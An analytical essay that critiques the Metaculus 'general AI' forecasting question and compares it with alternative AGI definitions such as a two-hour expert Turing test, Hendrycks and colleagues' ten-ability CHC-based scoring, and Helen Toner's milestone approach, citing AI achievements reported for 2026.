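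Most of the requirements are narrow tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, solving short programming problems and assembling one model car. A system that does them well may do nothing else well. A developer could train a system for each of them, and at least one critic would not be surprised if a company did this for the publicity and then announced that it had built AGI.

Defenders of the question usually reply that a single unified system must meet all four requirements, so a bundle of specialized programs doesn't count. They argue that any system able to do four such different things would have to be general enough to do many others.

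The unified clause is too weak to guarantee general intelligence. It excludes systems made of separate parts, but it still lets a developer train one large network on each task in turn: first on exam questions, then on interview problems, then on thousands of attempts at assembling the model Ferrari. That network could do all the tasks, and could explain an exam answer or name the part it was holding, but it might still be very bad at assembling a bookcase. The rules require "general robotic capabilities", but assembling the car is the only evidence of them that a developer has to provide.

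Defenders add that nobody seems to have trained a model this way, even for the weak question, where the exam and the game would be easier targets. This is reassuring because it suggests that developers aren't interested, but it doesn't strengthen the clause.

The Turing test is a better safeguard because its judges can bring up anything, so a developer can't prepare for a known set of questions. A judge could invent a card game, explain the rules, play a few hands and then ask how to make the game fairer. Judges would soon notice if a model was good only at exams, coding and assembling a model car. Most of the evidence of general intelligence would therefore come from this one requirement, and its wording lets the organizers set the pass mark.

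Even a well-run Turing test doesn't cover work that takes longer than a conversation. In early 2026, Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI was still worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom. It was also bad at dealing with people who were trying to cheat it, and at learning from more than about a week of experience. The exam and coding problems take much less time than such work. Building the model Ferrari is the only long task, taking a hobbyist 24 to 61 hours, but the builder follows printed instructions and rarely has to decide what to do next. A system could meet all four requirements and still be unable to replace most office workers.

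A small prediction market suggests that some people find this complaint convincing. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% in April 2026. It resolves to "yes" if the market's creator thinks, after the Metaculus question resolves, that calling the winning system AGI would be absurd. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether some fundamental limitation stops the system from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war, or whether it only needs more computing power and resources. If the creator is unsure, the market may resolve to a percentage based on a poll of a couple of AI safety researchers.

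The 76% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the market apparently had just seven traders, who had bet 77 units of play money. "Absurd" is a high bar, but the traders were predicting one person's opinion of a system that may be years away, and they won't find out whether they were right until it exists.

### Powerful systems that would not qualify

The objection that the list is too demanding is mostly about the requirement to assemble a model car. A system that could do all the work people do at a computer would transform the economy even if it couldn't handle physical objects, but it wouldn't meet the Metaculus requirements unless it could also control a robot.

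Research on AI itself is the most important case, because a system that did it well could speed up its own improvement. Todd thinks AI might automate this research before it can do most other jobs, and he put the chance of that happening before 2029 at about 25%. A system could pass his suggested test for this without being able to handle physical objects, since the test is whether progress would slow down more if a company stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers.

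The robot requirement has a reasonable defense. People do much of their work with their hands, and a system that can't do any of it lacks an ability that nearly everyone has. The requirement might not cause a long delay either, if automated researchers could quickly design better robots. But this defense shows that the robot belongs in a definition of *general* intelligence, not that the most important changes will come only after a system meets the requirement.

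### What AI had done by December 2026

Some of those changes have already begun. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model.

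Alpöge wrote the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The next day, the people who develop Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted every step.

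Another famous problem was solved that autumn. OpenAI had announced that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, some tiny part of a fluid can begin to flow infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine explained that mathematicians had long wondered whether this could happen or whether the solutions are always well behaved.

AI also does much of the work of building AI. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. In September, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026).

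The general AI question remained open through all of this, because a proof doesn't satisfy the requirements for a Turing test or a model car. That supports the critics who think the list has the wrong requirements. It includes building a model Ferrari, which a patient hobbyist can do, but not proving the Riemann hypothesis, which hardly anyone alive could have done. If the question was supposed to mark the point at which AI could contribute to the hardest intellectual work, AI passed that point while the question was still open.

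Claude can discuss history and write software as well as do mathematics, so it is more general than a chess program, which also beats everyone but only at chess. But a computer can check the results of mathematics and programming, which isn't true of most work. Lean can confirm a proof of any length, for example, but no program can confirm that someone has managed a hospital ward well. The successes of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence about work like managing a ward, which the four requirements also hardly test.

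It is also unclear how much the AI did alone. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof but did not describe how Alpöge and Claude had divided the work. An engineer may still decide what code Claude should write, and by Anthropic's own measure, Claude did not lead the other 74% of the company's research. Outsiders can only partly check such figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

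### One test in place of four

Barnett came to prefer the definition in his 2022 question about a two-hour Turing test with expert judges. Commenting on a post that had cited his work, he said that the definition it used was out of date and that he thought the 2022 question defined AGI more clearly and thoroughly. The 2022 question has no exam, coding or robot requirement.

Using a single test with expert judges has several advantages. MMLU and APPS are fixed sets of problems that contain mistakes and have been online for years. Expert judges can ask about the same subjects in their own words, request a short program, and change their questions as AI improves. They also know how current AI fails, so they can concentrate on its weaknesses. Nobody has to decide whether the system is unified, because the judges see only how it behaves.

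But the single test doesn't guarantee broad knowledge. An AI passes by seeming as human as the confederates, and people know little about most subjects. Ordinary people averaged 34.5% on MMLU. The confederates in Barnett's 2022 test are experts on AI, so the machine would have to know that field well, but it could say it didn't know law or medicine. To average 90% on MMLU, it would have to know those subjects too.

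The results would also be harder to check than those of an exam, which anyone can rerun, because nobody can repeat a conversation with the same judges in the same state of mind.

On balance, the change probably makes the question a better test of general intelligence, since models met the exam requirement long before they could reasonably be called general. The serious loss is the robot requirement, because conversation can't show whether a system can handle a five-millimeter screw.

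### Ten abilities in place of four tasks

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) offers a more detailed alternative. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks had led the work on MMLU and APPS, the two datasets in the general AI question, but the new definition does not depend on any fixed dataset. It describes tasks, gives examples and lets graders use the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a system can do well on a dataset without having mastered the task behind it. They also advise graders to rephrase questions, in case a company has trained its model on the originals.

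The definition is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of research on mental tests. The definition covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. The points for each ability are divided among smaller skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, finding the rule behind a pattern is worth four points, deduction and working out what other people believe are worth two each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules are worth one each. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten for this ability, losing two points on finding patterns and one on adapting.

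The table gives an example task for each ability and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out the probability of a dice roll | 4% | 10% |
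| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around flights and a meeting | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
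| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, a weakness that the Metaculus requirements could miss. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute Turing tests, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. A model can process a whole conversation of that length at once, so the judge doesn't notice that the model won't retain it the next day. The messages from Metaculus's two-hour test would probably fit as well.

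Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. They argue that feeding a model its entire history takes a lot of computing power and fails for work that builds on days or weeks of experience. Looking up facts online can similarly hide a model's inability to recall them reliably.

"A Definition of AGI" leaves out physical skill in order to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. One visual task shows a suitcase and asks which path the zipper should follow to close it. The system only has to pick the right path, so it could score 100% without being able to close a suitcase.

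A separate term, "Replacement AI", refers to an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. "Recursive AI" refers to an AI that can carry out all of AI research without human help. Such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Keeping these ideas separate avoids the argument over whether an AI that excels at research but can't do physical work should count as general.

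A total score can still mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore objects to adding up the scores, and uses averages that penalize uneven abilities. It divides each ability's score by its maximum of ten points, raises the results to a power *p*, averages them and takes the *p*th root. GPT-5 gets its ordinary score of 57% when *p* is 1, and 49% when *p* is 0.5. Its score approaches zero as *p* does, because it scores zero on one of the ten abilities.

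The choice of *p* and the equal weighting of all ten abilities are matters of judgment. Reaction time probably matters less than reasoning for most jobs, yet speed gets the same weight. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't settle whether a good answer to a prompt is enough. Somebody who cares about AI acting independently could therefore reject a system with a perfect score. Todd doubts that even 100% would be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities may be hard to turn into a test.

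The ten scores describe what a system can do far more informatively than a pass or fail on the Metaculus list. They would make a worse forecasting question, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to arrive at different totals. Someone also has to grade each new model, and in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, although several generations of stronger models had come out since.

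### Whether the term is still useful

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks better definitions won't solve the problem. In a 2026 essay she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", a group of related ideas with no clear boundary. When people coined the term in the early 2000s, AI was so far from all of these ideas that the differences between them hardly mattered. The word "general" just distinguished AGI from programs that could only filter spam or read zip codes.

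Toner argues that AI has now met some definitions of AGI but falls well short of others, because its abilities are "jagged", or very uneven. Had AI improved smoothly from the level of a child to that of a professor, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. Two people can argue about dates for a long time before noticing that one means an existing chatbot with access to tools and the other means an AI that could run civilization without humans.

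She recommends naming a specific milestone and explaining why it would change things. For instance, fully automated AI research could set off very rapid progress, and an AI as adaptable as a human could cause massive job losses. An AI that could supply its own energy and chips would no longer need people.

The general AI question follows half of this advice, in that its rules are much more specific than its title, though some forecasters may respond mainly to the title. But if a machine can already pass exams and write code, there is no obvious reason why the world should change once it can also assemble a model Ferrari.

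Toner's own milestones would also need rules, which aren't easy to write. Another Metaculus question is meant to cover AI that designs AI. Its forecasters predict when a system could build a programming system that could, in turn, write speech-recognition software from scratch. Some commenters think this has already happened, since a current model can write a short program that trains a standard design on public recordings. Others may take "from scratch" to mean that the AI has to invent a new design. This milestone is much closer to the ones Toner recommends, but forecasters may not agree on whether AI has already reached it.
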